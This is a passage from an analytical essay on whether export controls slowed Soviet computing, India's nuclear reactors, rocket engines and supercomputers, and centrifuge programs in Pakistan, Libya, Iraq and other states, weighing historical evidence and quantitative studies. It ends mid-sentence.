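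Soviet officials started work on a replacement as soon as IBM's success was apparent, and first announced it in December 1967. They brought in their East European allies, some of whom wanted an original design. East Germany was already working on IBM-compatible machines and argued for that approach, which won. Its main attraction was that a compatible machine could use, for free, software on which IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of man-years.

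The embargo could do little to stop the Soviet bloc from copying IBM's System/360. Thousands of the machines were in use around the world, the manuals were easy to get, and several bloc countries had legally bought small and medium-sized models with their software. The hardware was harder to copy. Engineers in the bloc designed their own circuits to carry out IBM's instructions, which took them as long as IBM had taken to develop the original. The resulting family, Ryad, went into production in 1972. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing, gives the target as 35,000 machines across the Warsaw Pact by 1980. Goodman, writing in 1979, counted several thousand in operation.

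### Smuggling and espionage

The fullest account of illegal acquisition is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). In one of the two Soviet programs it describes, the commission that oversaw weapons development gathered requests from designers and passed them to the intelligence services, which looked for single samples and documents to copy. In the early 1980s designers made more than 3,500 requests a year, and the services met about a third. The Soviet version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor, a computer's central processor on one chip, even imitated the American part number.

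The other program bought production equipment in bulk, often through dummy firms and false export papers. Between the early 1970s and early 1980s it brought in more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of which were not under export control. As many as 100 million finished chips a year may also have reached the Soviet bloc through trading companies. That estimate does not fit the Malasheviches' claim that foreign samples arrived only in "scanty quantities". According to the Pentagon, the equipment cut the Western lead in chips from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. The Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls, so it had reason to make the losses look serious.

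The Soviet Union made poor use of much of the technology that got past the embargo. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, found in Soviet archives that ministries and enterprises bid against one another for the same foreign machines. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all seek the same IBM computer. In *Longer Leadtimes* (1984), the CIA estimated that two to seven years generally passed between the first interest in an import and its operation in a factory.

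### How far behind

| Period | Technology | Soviet lag in years | Source of dates or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | First stored-program computer | 2 (behind Britain) | Goodman |
| 1964 | Transistorized computers in serial production | About 4 | Goodman |
| Early 1970s | Mainframes (Ryad against System/360) | 7 to 8 | CIA |
| Mid-1970s | Chips | 10 to 12 | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
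| Late 1970s | Mainframes (Ryad-2 against System/370) | 7 to 8 | CIA |
| 1985 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 | CIA |
| 1985 | High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 | CIA |
| 1985 | Supercomputers | At least 9 | CIA |

The 1964 figure compares the Soviet M-220 with IBM's 1400 series, and the supercomputer figure rests on the CIA's view that the first Soviet machine would not appear before 1985. Most of these estimates compare the dates when each side first delivered a similar product. Counting quality and volume lengthens the lag, by about four years for mainframes. Firms outside the communist world shipped an estimated 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA thought, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

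The estimates for chips are the least consistent. In 1985 the Pentagon put the Soviet chip industry four to six years behind, and in 1986 a CIA report put it eight to nine years behind. Asia Times puts the overall lag in electronics at seven to ten years by the late 1980s. The gap in chips may have narrowed and then widened again, or the analysts may have measured different things. It is clearer that the lag in computers grew, since every estimate from the 1970s and 1980s is well above the two years of 1951.

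### Embargo, planning or copying

The embargo was in place before the MESM ran, so its existence alone does not explain why the lag grew. Soviet choices explain much of that growth. For years the leadership treated computers as calculating machines for scientists and engineers. In the United States, businesses wanted computers for payrolls and records, and this demand paid for better memory, printers and software. Goodman argues that the Soviet military could have had more powerful transistorized computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them. Moscow also restricted its specialists' travel and made less use of Western contacts than it could have. The East Germans and Hungarians, under the same embargo, had closer contact with Western computing and may have been more capable for their size.

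The Soviet Union struggled even with some technology it could get from abroad. A Japanese company sold it a complete factory for plated-wire memory, an expensive type that resists radiation, and handed the plant over in Yerevan in December 1976. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA's sources blamed poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. The Soviet bloc could also get IBM's programs easily, yet in 1985 the CIA still put the Soviets five to ten years behind in large software systems.

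The CIA's list of reasons for the Soviet lag in computers includes rigid planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas, weak incentives to innovate and poor customer support, but not export controls. Goodman found that, up to the early 1970s, substantial efforts to obtain Western technology had little effect on Soviet computing as a whole, except in a narrow technical sense.

After that, though, Western technology mattered much more. Goodman describes the whole Ryad project as based on a massive transfer of Western technology, and thought that Soviet plans for computing depended on a continuing supply. The CIA expected future Soviet progress to depend heavily on Western and Japanese hardware and software, and thought that complete factories or detailed know-how could narrow a particular gap, at least for a time. If so, withholding them must have kept some gaps wider. The best evidence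 for this is the chipmaking equipment. If 2,500 smuggled and purchased machines really helped to halve the lag in chips, the lack of such machines had caused part of that lag. The Soviet system probably caused most of the lag in computers, and the embargo probably added to it, particularly in chips, where production depends on a long chain of precise tools.

Copying IBM is a less convincing explanation for the Soviet lag. It may have kept the lag from shrinking, because Soviet engineers started after IBM had finished, and both generations of Ryad computers came seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied. But copying did not create the lag, since the Soviet Union was already behind when it decided to copy, and its own design had just failed. Japanese companies also adopted IBM's architecture, and Goodman considered them the most successful of all who did.

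There is even less support for the idea that denial sped the Soviets up. The embargo and Moscow's own isolation gave Soviet producers a home market with few foreign competitors, as advocates of the infant-industry argument recommend. But customers had no power over these producers. Planners assigned buyers to factories and judged the factories mainly by how many processors they made, so managers neglected disk drives, printers and repairs. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. At one institute in Uzbekistan, a Ryad computer without air conditioning overheated and ran three hours a day, when the norm was 15. Low output also limited learning by doing, because Soviet plants had far fewer chances to find the kind of production faults that American chipmakers said they found quickly in large runs.

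In its study of lead times, the CIA suggested that a technology might spread through the Soviet economy faster if Soviet engineers developed it themselves, because they seldom began work on a domestic version of an import until the import had run in a trial factory. This is a point in favor of acceleration, but it concerns how widely the economy used a technology. Individual users could still get it sooner by importing.

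### The military gap

Supporters of the embargo can accept most of this and still think it was worthwhile, because its purpose was military. The Heritage Foundation, which wanted to keep CoCom after the Cold War, argued that superiority in military technology had done perhaps more than anything else to defeat the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry describe CoCom's leaks at length, but they also conclude that for practical purposes it worked.

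Soviet weapons designers managed with weaker computers for a long time. They put three on each intercontinental missile in case one failed. Single computers did fail in flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test lost as a result. The agency seldom found that computer technology had delayed a particular weapons program. The exceptions were systems that needed very fast machines, such as missile defense and real-time command networks, which it believed the Soviets had delayed, scaled back or gone without. A 1983 intelligence estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind in general but up to 15 years behind in some vital areas of computing. How much of this gap was due to the embargo is as uncertain as it is for civilian computers.

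### How China after 2019 differs

If the Soviet system caused most of the lag, the Soviet record is a poor guide to how similar restrictions will affect China. Soviet computer makers sold to assigned customers within the Soviet bloc and never became serious competitors abroad. Chinese electronics firms sell to a huge home market and to the rest of the world, and many are private companies that lose money if customers leave. Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official, observes that the end of meaningful export controls after the Cold War fueled China's growth but not Russia's, and he attributes Russia's continuing military lag to its lack of a commercial industrial base. The comparison is rough because Russia's economy collapsed in the 1990s, but it suggests that access to Western technology alone would not have saved the Soviet industry.

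Galeev and Sastry note other differences between the Soviet and Chinese cases. CoCom existed before transistors transformed electronics, whereas Washington must now build a coalition against a country already deeply integrated into the world's chip supply chains. China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals used in many electronic components. It has also recruited engineers from ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, while the Soviet Union had few foreign engineers besides Staros and Barr.

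Advanced chips are harder to copy now than in the Soviet era, which works against China. In 1985 the Pentagon expected copying to become much harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the processing steps behind them. An advanced chip now has billions of transistors, and the machines that make it are far harder to reproduce than anything engineers in Zelenograd had to build.

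## India's reactors, rockets and supercomputers, 1974 to 2014

India lost access to three technologies in less than twenty years. Canada and the United States withdrew nuclear help after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The United States refused it a powerful Cray supercomputer in 1987, and in 1993 American pressure stopped Russia from teaching it to build hydrogen-fueled rocket engines. Each time, the Indian government wanted independence and funded a domestic substitute, but development times varied widely. After losing access, India took about four years to build a supercomputer, nine to build a power reactor without foreign partners, and twenty to fly its own hydrogen-fueled engine successfully.

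### Foreign help before the 1974 test

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear program, wanted the country to master every stage of nuclear technology, but he took foreign help wherever he could get it. Britain supplied drawings and fuel for India's first reactor, which started up in 1956. Canada then gave India a 40-megawatt research reactor, CIRUS, as foreign aid. Dianuke's *Exporting Disaster* (2016), which reprints a 1996 report by a Canadian anti-nuclear campaign, says Canada paid $9.5 million of the total cost of about $17 million. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. A reactor that contains it can therefore run on natural uranium, and it also makes plutonium efficiently.

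India promised to use the CIRUS reactor only for peaceful purposes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). But Ramana, a physicist and critic of the program, reports in *Nuclear Power in India* (2006) that Bhabha refused any controls on the spent fuel, which contained the plutonium. Ramana also reports that 1,104 Indian scientists went to American nuclear facilities to learn between 1955 and 1974, and that 263 trained in Canada before 1971.

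General Electric then built two power reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and handed them over ready to run in 1969. Canada agreed in 1963 and 1966 to help build two heavy-water reactors in Rajasthan, and gave India the design data for free. Indian suppliers provided 55 percent of the content of Rajasthan 1 and were to provide 75 percent of Rajasthan 2. The Canadian design suited India because it needed no enriched uranium. It also held its fuel in hundreds of narrow tubes, so Indian factories did not have to make a huge steel pressure vessel.

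Accounts differ on whether India had foreign help with the plant at Trombay that extracted plutonium from the spent fuel. Vaidyanathan and Kale (2022), who both worked at an Indian nuclear research center, write in *India's nuclear power program* that India built it without foreign collaboration. Ramana reports that an American firm, Vitro International, had the contract for the blueprints. Both accounts could be right if Indian engineers built the plant from American plans.

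### After the Canadians left

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation four days later and formally ended it in 1976, after India refused inspections anywhere except at the two Rajasthan reactors. The United States supplied fuel to Tarapur for several more years, and then France took over. Ramana notes that Indian plants also continued to buy some foreign components and hire a few foreign consultants.

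Rajasthan 2 was about half built when the Canadians left. Indian engineers finished it, and it began supplying electricity in November 1980, 14 years after the contract. Rajasthan 1, with Canadian help throughout, had taken nine years. The five extra years are a rough measure of the delay caused by the cutoff, although there were other problems too. Vaidyanathan and Kale report that it took four years to find materials and a manufacturer and place orders, and five to make the two end shields that close off the reactor vessel. Heavy water had been scarce even before the test. Canada had promised 230 tonnes for Rajasthan 1 but could spare only 150, and the Soviet Union supplied the rest.

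Madras 1 was the first power reactor that India built on its own. It took 14 years and reached the grid in July 1983. Vaidyanathan and Kale blame the delay on the Canadian embargo, a four-year wait for heavy water, and the time Indian manufacturers needed to reach nuclear standards. India took nearly thirty years to become self-sufficient in heavy water.

Canadian help had not guaranteed good results either. Rajasthan 1 copied an Ontario plant that was not yet running when the two countries signed the contract. One of its end shields leaked soon after start-up, and its operators eventually had to cut its output from 220 megawatts to 100. Canadian engineers later improved their design, but India was slow to benefit. The early Canadian reactors had fuel tubes made of an alloy that turned brittle with use, and later Canadian ones used a better alloy. According to the report that Dianuke reprints,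 India kept using the old alloy in every heavy-water reactor before Kakrapar 2, which opened in 1995.

Isolation also led India to develop at least one unusual reactor fuel. France was to supply highly enriched uranium for a small fast breeder, a type of reactor that can make more plutonium than it uses. The deal fell through after the 1974 test, so Indian engineers ran the reactor on a mixture of plutonium and uranium carbides, which no other operating reactor uses. The breeder was due in 1976 but did not start up until October 1985. By 2006 it had never produced more than 17.5 of its planned 40 megawatts of heat.

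India's heavy-water reactors improved steadily. Indian designers revised the 220-megawatt model in the 1980s, then enlarged it to 540 megawatts for two units that opened in 2005 and 2006, and to 700 megawatts for one that reached the grid in 2021. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* reports that until the mid-1990s Indian reactors' output, as a share of their potential, was among the lowest in the world, and attributes this to the country's isolation. That share rose from 60 percent in 1995 to 85 percent in 2001–02. Ramana, who opposes nuclear power in India, accepts that the reactors cost about the same to build as those on the world market, or less, mainly because Indian labor is cheap. But according to Businessworld, 17 of 19 heavy-water reactors finished well over budget and behind schedule.

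### Bhabha's 8,000 megawatts

India's nuclear officials forecast far more capacity than they built, both before and after the cutoff.

| Target year | Forecast capacity (MW) | Date of forecast | Actual capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8,000 | 1954 | About 600 |
| 1987 | 20,000–25,000 | 1962 | About 950 |
| 2000 | 43,500 | 1969 | 2,720 |
| 2024 | 13,480 | 2018 | 7,425 |

Bhabha made the 1954 forecast, and the 2024 figures come from Tellis's *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India* (2024). By August 2026 capacity had reached 8,780 megawatts, according to an official factsheet quoted in IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026). So India passed Bhabha's figure in the mid-2020s, about 45 years late. World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026) reports that Rajasthan 8, another 700-megawatt reactor, sustained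 its first chain reaction on 30 November 2026. It will bring the total to 9,480 megawatts when it enters service.

The cutoff explains little of the shortfall from Bhabha's forecast for 1980, which was out of reach before any country denied India technology. In May 1974 India had six power reactors running or under construction, two of about 160 megawatts at Tarapur and four of 220 megawatts in Rajasthan and Madras. With all six at full power by 1980, they would have supplied about 1,200 megawatts.

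Rajasthan 8 also makes it less clear how much of the later delay was due to denial. Construction began in September 2011, three years after India regained access to nuclear trade, and the reactor took 15 years to reach its first chain reaction, longer than Madras 1 took under embargo. The comparison is imperfect because Rajasthan 8 is much larger and has a newer design. But India also had many domestic causes of delay. Tellis lists the cost of borrowing, disputes over land, and a habit of ordering reactors one or two at a time, which left suppliers without steady work. Work on a 500-megawatt design began in 1981, but the government ordered almost nothing between 1990 and 1997. Vaidyanathan and Kale think that if it had approved a fleet of these larger reactors after the Narora plant, India would have had its present heavy-water capacity by about 2000.

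Tellis does find "much truth" in the official complaint that denial caused the program long delays and cost overruns. But he points out that this undermines another cherished belief, that the program was always self-reliant. If losing foreign help did so much damage, the program must have depended on it. He gives Indian engineers full credit for their achievements after 1974, including the larger reactors and the heavy-water plants, but insists that the reactors descend from a Canadian design.

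In *How India's autonomous pursuit helped it gain nuclear capability against all odds*, Anil Kakodkar, who worked on the 1974 test and later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, agrees that denial "considerably delayed" nuclear power. But he says it also strengthened the pursuit of self-reliance, which he credits for India's present capability. Ramana, who is more skeptical of the nuclear establishment, argues that sanctions gave it an excuse for every failure and let it present even routine progress as heroic.

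Kakodkar is probably right that India learned to do more for itself than it would have under open trade. Heavy water is the clearest example. But India may not have needed all these skills, since Ramana considers much of the investment uneconomic. Neither Kakodkar nor Tellis claims that denial brought India nuclear electricity any sooner.

### The engine Russia agreed to sell

India's space agency, ISRO, wanted a cryogenic engine, which burns hydrogen and oxygen chilled until they are liquid, to put two-tonne communications satellites into high orbit. The Wire's *Why ISRO's New Engine and Mk III Rocket Are Reasons to Forget* gives the exhaust speed as about 4.55 kilometers a second, against 3.42 for a common pair of propellants that can be stored at ordinary temperatures. The faster exhaust means each tonne of propellant gives more push. But hydrogen liquefies only at −253°C, leaks easily,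 and makes ordinary metals brittle.

ISRO missed several chances to start early, according to Frontline. A small team began work in 1971 and built a simple engine that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, but the agency closed the project three years later. In the mid-1970s a French company offered its hydrogen engine for 10 million rupees. ISRO declined because it wanted all its engineers working on Viking, another French engine whose technology it was acquiring. In December 1982 the agency's chairman, Satish Dhawan, set up a new study team. A year later the team produced a 15-volume report, which recommended that India develop an engine with ten tonnes of thrust. Money for a small test version came only in 1986.

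ISRO then decided to import the technology. It estimated that an engine would take 15 years to develop from scratch but six with foreign help. Japan refused, talks with the United States failed, and the French now wanted a thousand times their earlier price. In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two complete rocket stages and the technology to make them for 2.35 billion rupees. Two months earlier the Indian government had approved a rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine, for launch in 1995–96, but ISRO now planned to use the Soviet stage instead.

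The contract was far outside the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which call for a strong presumption against exporting liquid-fuel engines with a total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more. Total impulse is roughly the mass of propellant times the speed of the exhaust:

12,000 kg × 4,550 m/s ≈ 55 million newton-seconds

This is about 50 times the limit. S. Chandrashekar, who worked at ISRO headquarters, foresaw American sanctions and saw that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist them. According to The Week, he later said no one at the agency had been willing to listen.

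On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions that banned licensed exports to ISRO and Glavkosmos, imports from them, and government contracts with them. Scherr (1992), in *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*, quotes the State Department's reason: "There's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes." Washington also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, much more than India was paying. Russia would receive $400 million for work on the International Space Station and permission to launch foreign commercial satellites. In July 1993 Glavkosmos told India that it could not transfer the technology.

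Under a revised contract, Russia supplied seven finished stages and two mock-ups, but did not teach India how to make them. A Russian stage first flew on an Indian rocket in April 2001 and underperformed. ISRO used six of the seven, and only two of those launches succeeded. Frontline attributes two of the failures to the Russian stages and two to ISRO's booster motors. The first Indian-made cryogenic stage failed in April 2010, when a hydrogen pump shut down about a second after starting. The next one worked on 5 January 2014, though The Wire describes its engine as Russian technology with some differences.

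### What two decades of delay achieved

More than twenty years passed between the Russian withdrawal and that flight, but denial did not cause all of the delay. If Russia had kept its promise and ISRO's six-year estimate had been right, India would have been making its own engines by about 1997, 17 years earlier than it did. The estimate was probably too optimistic, since the rocket was more than five years late even with a finished Russian stage. A delay of 10 to 15 years from the denial seems a fairer guess. India might also have lost less time if it had never tried to import the technology. ISRO estimated that steady work from 1986 would have produced an engine in about 2001.

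The stated aim was to limit missile proliferation, but delaying India's cryogenic stage did little to achieve it. Indian long-range missiles use solid fuel, which can stay in the missile for years, whereas a cryogenic rocket takes days to prepare for launch, according to The Wire. India tested the Agni-V, which has a range of more than 5,000 kilometers, in April 2012, while it was still trying to get its cryogenic stage to work. Some early American and Soviet missiles burned liquid oxygen with kerosene, but both countries moved to fuels that were easier to store.

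The better argument for the sanctions is that India would have gained know-how along with the engines. Frontline gives the official rationale, that experience in fitting rocket stages together would also help in building long-range missiles. But India already had much of this experience, having put a satellite into orbit with a four-stage solid-fuel rocket in 1980. The United States may have gained more from Russia's side of the bargain, a commitment to the missile regime's guidelines, because Russia had far more missile technology to sell than this one engine.

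Meanwhile India had to pay foreign companies to launch its two-tonne communications satellites. The Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle, the agency's most reliable rocket, is a better example for the Indian think tank that credits the missile regime with spurring India's cheap launch industry, but the evidence is still mixed. The Indian government approved the rocket in 1982, five years before the missile regime existed. Its second-stage engine is based on the French Viking, which ISRO engineers had spent a combined 100 years in France helping to develop, so foreign teaching contributed at least as much to the rocket as denial did.

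### The Cray and PARAM

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer with two processors, mainly to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that India would also use it to design nuclear weapons. In 1987 they refused that model but allowed the sale of a one-processor Cray X-MP/14 to a weather center in New Delhi, a sale left out of the popular story that America denied India a Cray.

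Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's government responded by founding the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune in 1988 and giving it three years to build an Indian supercomputer. Its engineers divided each problem among many cheap microprocessors, whereas the Cray got its speed from one or two very fast, specially made processors. In 1991 they unveiled the PARAM 8000, which used transputers, chips that the British company Inmos had designed to work together in large numbers. Its largest version had a peak speed of about one gigaflop, or a billion calculations a second, about twice the peak of the Cray that Washington had refused. In practice PARAM was often much slower than its peak, because many programs were hard to divide among so many processors.

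PARAM is the best Indian example of denial speeding up domestic production. The refusal clearly prompted the project, and the engineers met their deadline. But they had earlier work to draw on. India's National Aeronautical Laboratory had built a small parallel computer in 1986, and American and British companies were already selling parallel machines. India would probably have built parallel computers in the 1990s anyway, though perhaps later and with less money.

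The United States had restricted finished supercomputers, but India could still buy microprocessors, and this helped a great deal. The Pune engineers did the difficult work of designing the connections between processors and writing the software, but they did not have to make chips. Later PARAM machines used processors from Intel, Sun and IBM.

India's PARAM supercomputers were about six years behind the world's fastest machines in both 2003 and 2013, judging by the Top500 list, which ranks computers by their speed on a standard test. In June 2003 the PARAM Padma ranked 171st, and the leading machine, in Japan, was almost 70 times faster. Padma was fast enough to have led the list in late 1996. In June 2013 the PARAM Yuva II ranked 69th, and the leader, in China, was almost 90 times faster. Yuva II would have led the list in mid-2007.

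India's best result came from another group, a subsidiary of the Tata conglomerate. In November 2007 its EKA computer ranked fourth in the world, at about a quarter of the leader's speed. Tata's engineers had assembled it from Hewlett-Packard servers with Intel processors. The government had first wanted a Cray for India's weather forecasters, who were still buying Crays in the 2000s.

### What India could still buy, and the 2008 waiver

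India wanted independence in all three technologies, so motive cannot explain why one substitute took four years and another took twenty. The time depended more on what India could still buy or had already learned. The Pune engineers could buy the hardest parts of a supercomputer. The reactor builders had a Canadian design, years of training and a half-built plant to learn from, but they had to develop their own suppliers of heavy water and large components. ISRO had seven finished rocket stages and still needed two decades to make one that worked. This fits the American Defense Science Board's view that a country learns little about how to manufacture a product by possessing it.

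| Measure | Power reactors | Cryogenic engines | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Indian-built success after denial | 1983 | 2014 | 1991 |
| Frontier gap | Largest unit 700 MW, when 1,000 MW or more is common abroad | 27 years after the first Soviet flight | About six years in 2003 and 2013 |
| Volume | 19 reactors on the grid by 2026 | One successful flight by January 2014 | Small numbers, some for export |
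| Remaining dependence | Uranium | Russian-derived design | Foreign processors |

A shortage of uranium brought the nuclear program closest to a halt. By 2006 Indian reactors and enrichment needed about 475 tonnes of domestic uranium a year, and Ramana estimates that Indian mines produced less than 300. After President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed in July 2005 to reopen nuclear trade, an unnamed official told the BBC that India had fuel only until the end of 2006 and that "we were desperate". In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that a buyer must accept inspections at all its nuclear plants. India placed its civilian reactors under inspection but not its weapons program.

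The waiver solved the fuel problem. A shortage had cut the output of Indian reactors between 2008 and 2010, but 14 reactors were running at rated capacity on imported uranium by 2017. Canada, the first country to cut India off, is a supplier again, and The Tribune reports a uranium agreement worth $2.6 billion. The waiver did much less to bring in foreign reactors. The only ones to open since 2008 are two Russian units at Kudankulam, which date from a 1988 agreement. Tellis blames India's 2010 liability law, which exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. India replaced that law in December 2025.

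The suppliers readmitted India to nuclear trade ten years after it openly tested nuclear weapons, without requiring it to give them up. The uranium shortage had probably not limited its arsenal much, because the two reactors that made plutonium for weapons needed only about 35 of the 475 tonnes. Nuclear denial mainly held back electricity supply, much as the loss of Russian engine technology held back communications satellites.

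## Centrifuge and missile programs in other excluded states since the 1970s

China, the Soviet Union and India were large states with thousands of scientists, and each funded its programs for decades. Many of the states that suppliers have tried to exclude since the 1970s were smaller or poorer. Most of these states sought ballistic missiles or gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium, and several never got what they wanted. Leaving these states out of the record would make denial look less effective than it has been.

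| Outcome | State and program | Where the technology came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built it largely alone | South Africa, enrichment | Mostly its own work | Six bombs, dismantled around 1990 |
| Obtained it from others | Pakistan, enrichment | Stolen European plans, imported parts, Chinese help | First bomb by 1990, test in 1998 |
| Obtained it from others | North Korea, enrichment | Pakistan | Its own centrifuges, probably by 2009 |
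| Obtained it from others | Iran, enrichment | Pakistan | Large plants, no known bomb by the end of 2025 |
| Obtained it from others | Iran, missiles | North Korea | Large arsenal, now mostly made at home |
| Stalled | Iraq, enrichment | Its own work with imported equipment | No bomb by 1991 |
| Stalled | Iraq, Badr-2000 missile | Argentina's Condor II | Never mass-produced |
| Gave up | Libya, enrichment | Pakistan | Surrendered in 2003 |
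| Gave up | Taiwan, plutonium | Partly France | Stopped under American pressure |
| Gave up | Argentina, Condor II missile | Partly West German firms | Cancelled in the early 1990s |

The categories are rough because every state that sought the bomb used more than one route, as Gheorghe points out in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), so "alone" is a matter of degree. South Africa comes closest to having worked alone. It was under a UN arms embargo from 1977, and when an associate of a Pakistani smuggling network offered it centrifuge designs in 1989, it thought the price was too high, according to Carnegie.

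### Pakistan and its customers

Pakistan's leaders decided to seek a bomb in 1972, weeks after losing a war to India. They first tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from reactor fuel, but France abandoned the sale in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan was also working on uranium enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked in the Dutch centrifuge program, had come home at the end of 1975 with stolen plans.

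Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the centrifuge plans Khan supplied slowed Pakistan down. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, did not explain the designers' choices, and described a model that Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, had already abandoned. Pakistan had been working on a simpler machine and had to redo its enrichment plans when it adopted Khan's. Montgomery cites an estimate by Kemp that the resulting centrifuge took six years to complete, while countries that developed a simple one on their own took two years on average. The comparison may be unfair to Khan, since some of those countries had much stronger industries than Pakistan, which might also have needed more than two years to develop a simple machine.

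Pakistan also had more useful help, from China. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that China supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, a bomb design and enrichment technology between 1981 and 1986, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully running. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled bomb to 1990, although Pakistani scientists have claimed they could have built one several years earlier. On Kroenig's date, the program took about 18 years, nearly twice as long as China's.

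Khan's network later sold to other states. Libya bought the most complete package, which Carnegie describes as a plant of 6,000 centrifuges, a factory to make more, and a bomb design. Six years after the first deliveries, Libya still had no working enrichment plant. Khan said later that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". American and British intelligence had known about the shipments since 2000, and in 2003 they had a ship stopped that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its program that December. Montgomery suspects that Libya had wanted the program as a bargaining chip as much as a way to get a weapon.

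North Korea had more success with centrifuges. It chose a better Pakistani model and soon learned to make the parts itself. The centrifuges probably enlarged its stockpile, but they did not bring forward its first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium.

Montgomery considers the spread of centrifuges, on the whole, a success for nonproliferation, because the programs were slow and intelligence agencies could look for the parts they had in common. That seems right for Libya, but it is harder to accept for North Korea and Iran, which both ended up with enrichment plants and the ability to build more.

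### Iraq

Iraq tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and spent billions of dollars without getting a bomb. Denial is a poor explanation for this failure, because the controls on Iraq were weak for most of that time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was supposed to coordinate them, but *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) shows from British archives that the group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. Its early guidelines also did not cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, and Iraq bought many of these in Europe.

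Kemp thinks the hard part today is running a research and development program. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the centrifuge study, Kemp says Libya "and possibly Iraq" were held back by their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. Iraq is the less certain case because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its program before anyone could see whether it would have succeeded with a few more years.

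Kemp adds that technical barriers can make such internal weaknesses worse. Controls may therefore harm badly run programs most, because they are less able to work around a missing part. Pakistan's program had serious problems, including rivalry between its plutonium and enrichment teams and almost no oversight of Khan, but it had a patient government and Chinese technicians.

### Kemp's twenty countries

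Kemp's 2014 study, the widest survey of what states can do without help, covers 21 centrifuge programs in 20 countries. Kemp interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, examined what a centrifuge requires, and used declassified American and British government studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), the study found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, which many or most of today's developing countries could arguably match.

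The change in scale since the 1940s explains much of this. During the war, the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp as writing that by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The technology needed for a bomb had not changed while ordinary states had become more capable, so the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

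Lagging behind the technological frontier matters much less for nuclear weapons than for chips. A centrifuge design that Europe abandoned in the 1970s can still produce material for a bomb, but a chip from that decade is useless for training AI. States that deny nuclear technology have to keep a program below a fixed standard, which gets harder over time.

Kemp therefore expects institutions that control technology to be inadequate, and wants policy to address why states seek weapons. Some states feel threatened, so other governments would have to reduce those threats. Others want status, so Kemp would strengthen norms so that leaders who sought the bomb would lose respect. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* describes the conclusion of Kemp's article as a call to rebalance policy, which depends too much on controls. That is milder than the article's title, *The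 Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, which suggests that controls are worthless.

The milder reading fits the evidence better. Kemp found that existing policies would not have stopped the historical programs, which leaves open how much they could delay one. A state with a working centrifuge also still has to build a plant, and then a bomb. In an older American study, published by the National Security Archive, the nuclear contractor Union Carbide concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need help from others with more experience to do it quickly.

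### What foreign help is worth

Kroenig tried to measure how much such help matters. The data cover every state in each year from 1945 to 2000 and show whether it had ever received "sensitive nuclear assistance". This means help designing or building a bomb, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or plutonium plant that could supply a bomb. Ordinary reactors, scientific exchanges and missiles do not count. Twelve states received sensitive assistance, and at least two sources confirmed each case.

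Kroenig then fitted a hazard model, which estimates how a factor changes the yearly chance that a state without the bomb will get one. A factor with coefficient b multiplies that chance by eᵇ. Among 156 states, b for sensitive help was 2.093, so help multiplied the chance by 8.1. Among the 18 states that had an active weapons program, b was 1.478, so help multiplied the chance by 4.4. The smaller figure is fairer for judging denial because it leaves out states that never tried. By that figure, a program with a 2 percent chance of success each year without help would have a nearly 9 percent chance with it.

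These estimates are imprecise. Nine states got the bomb in those years, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. For the 18 states, the standard error of 0.694 implies a 95 percent range of

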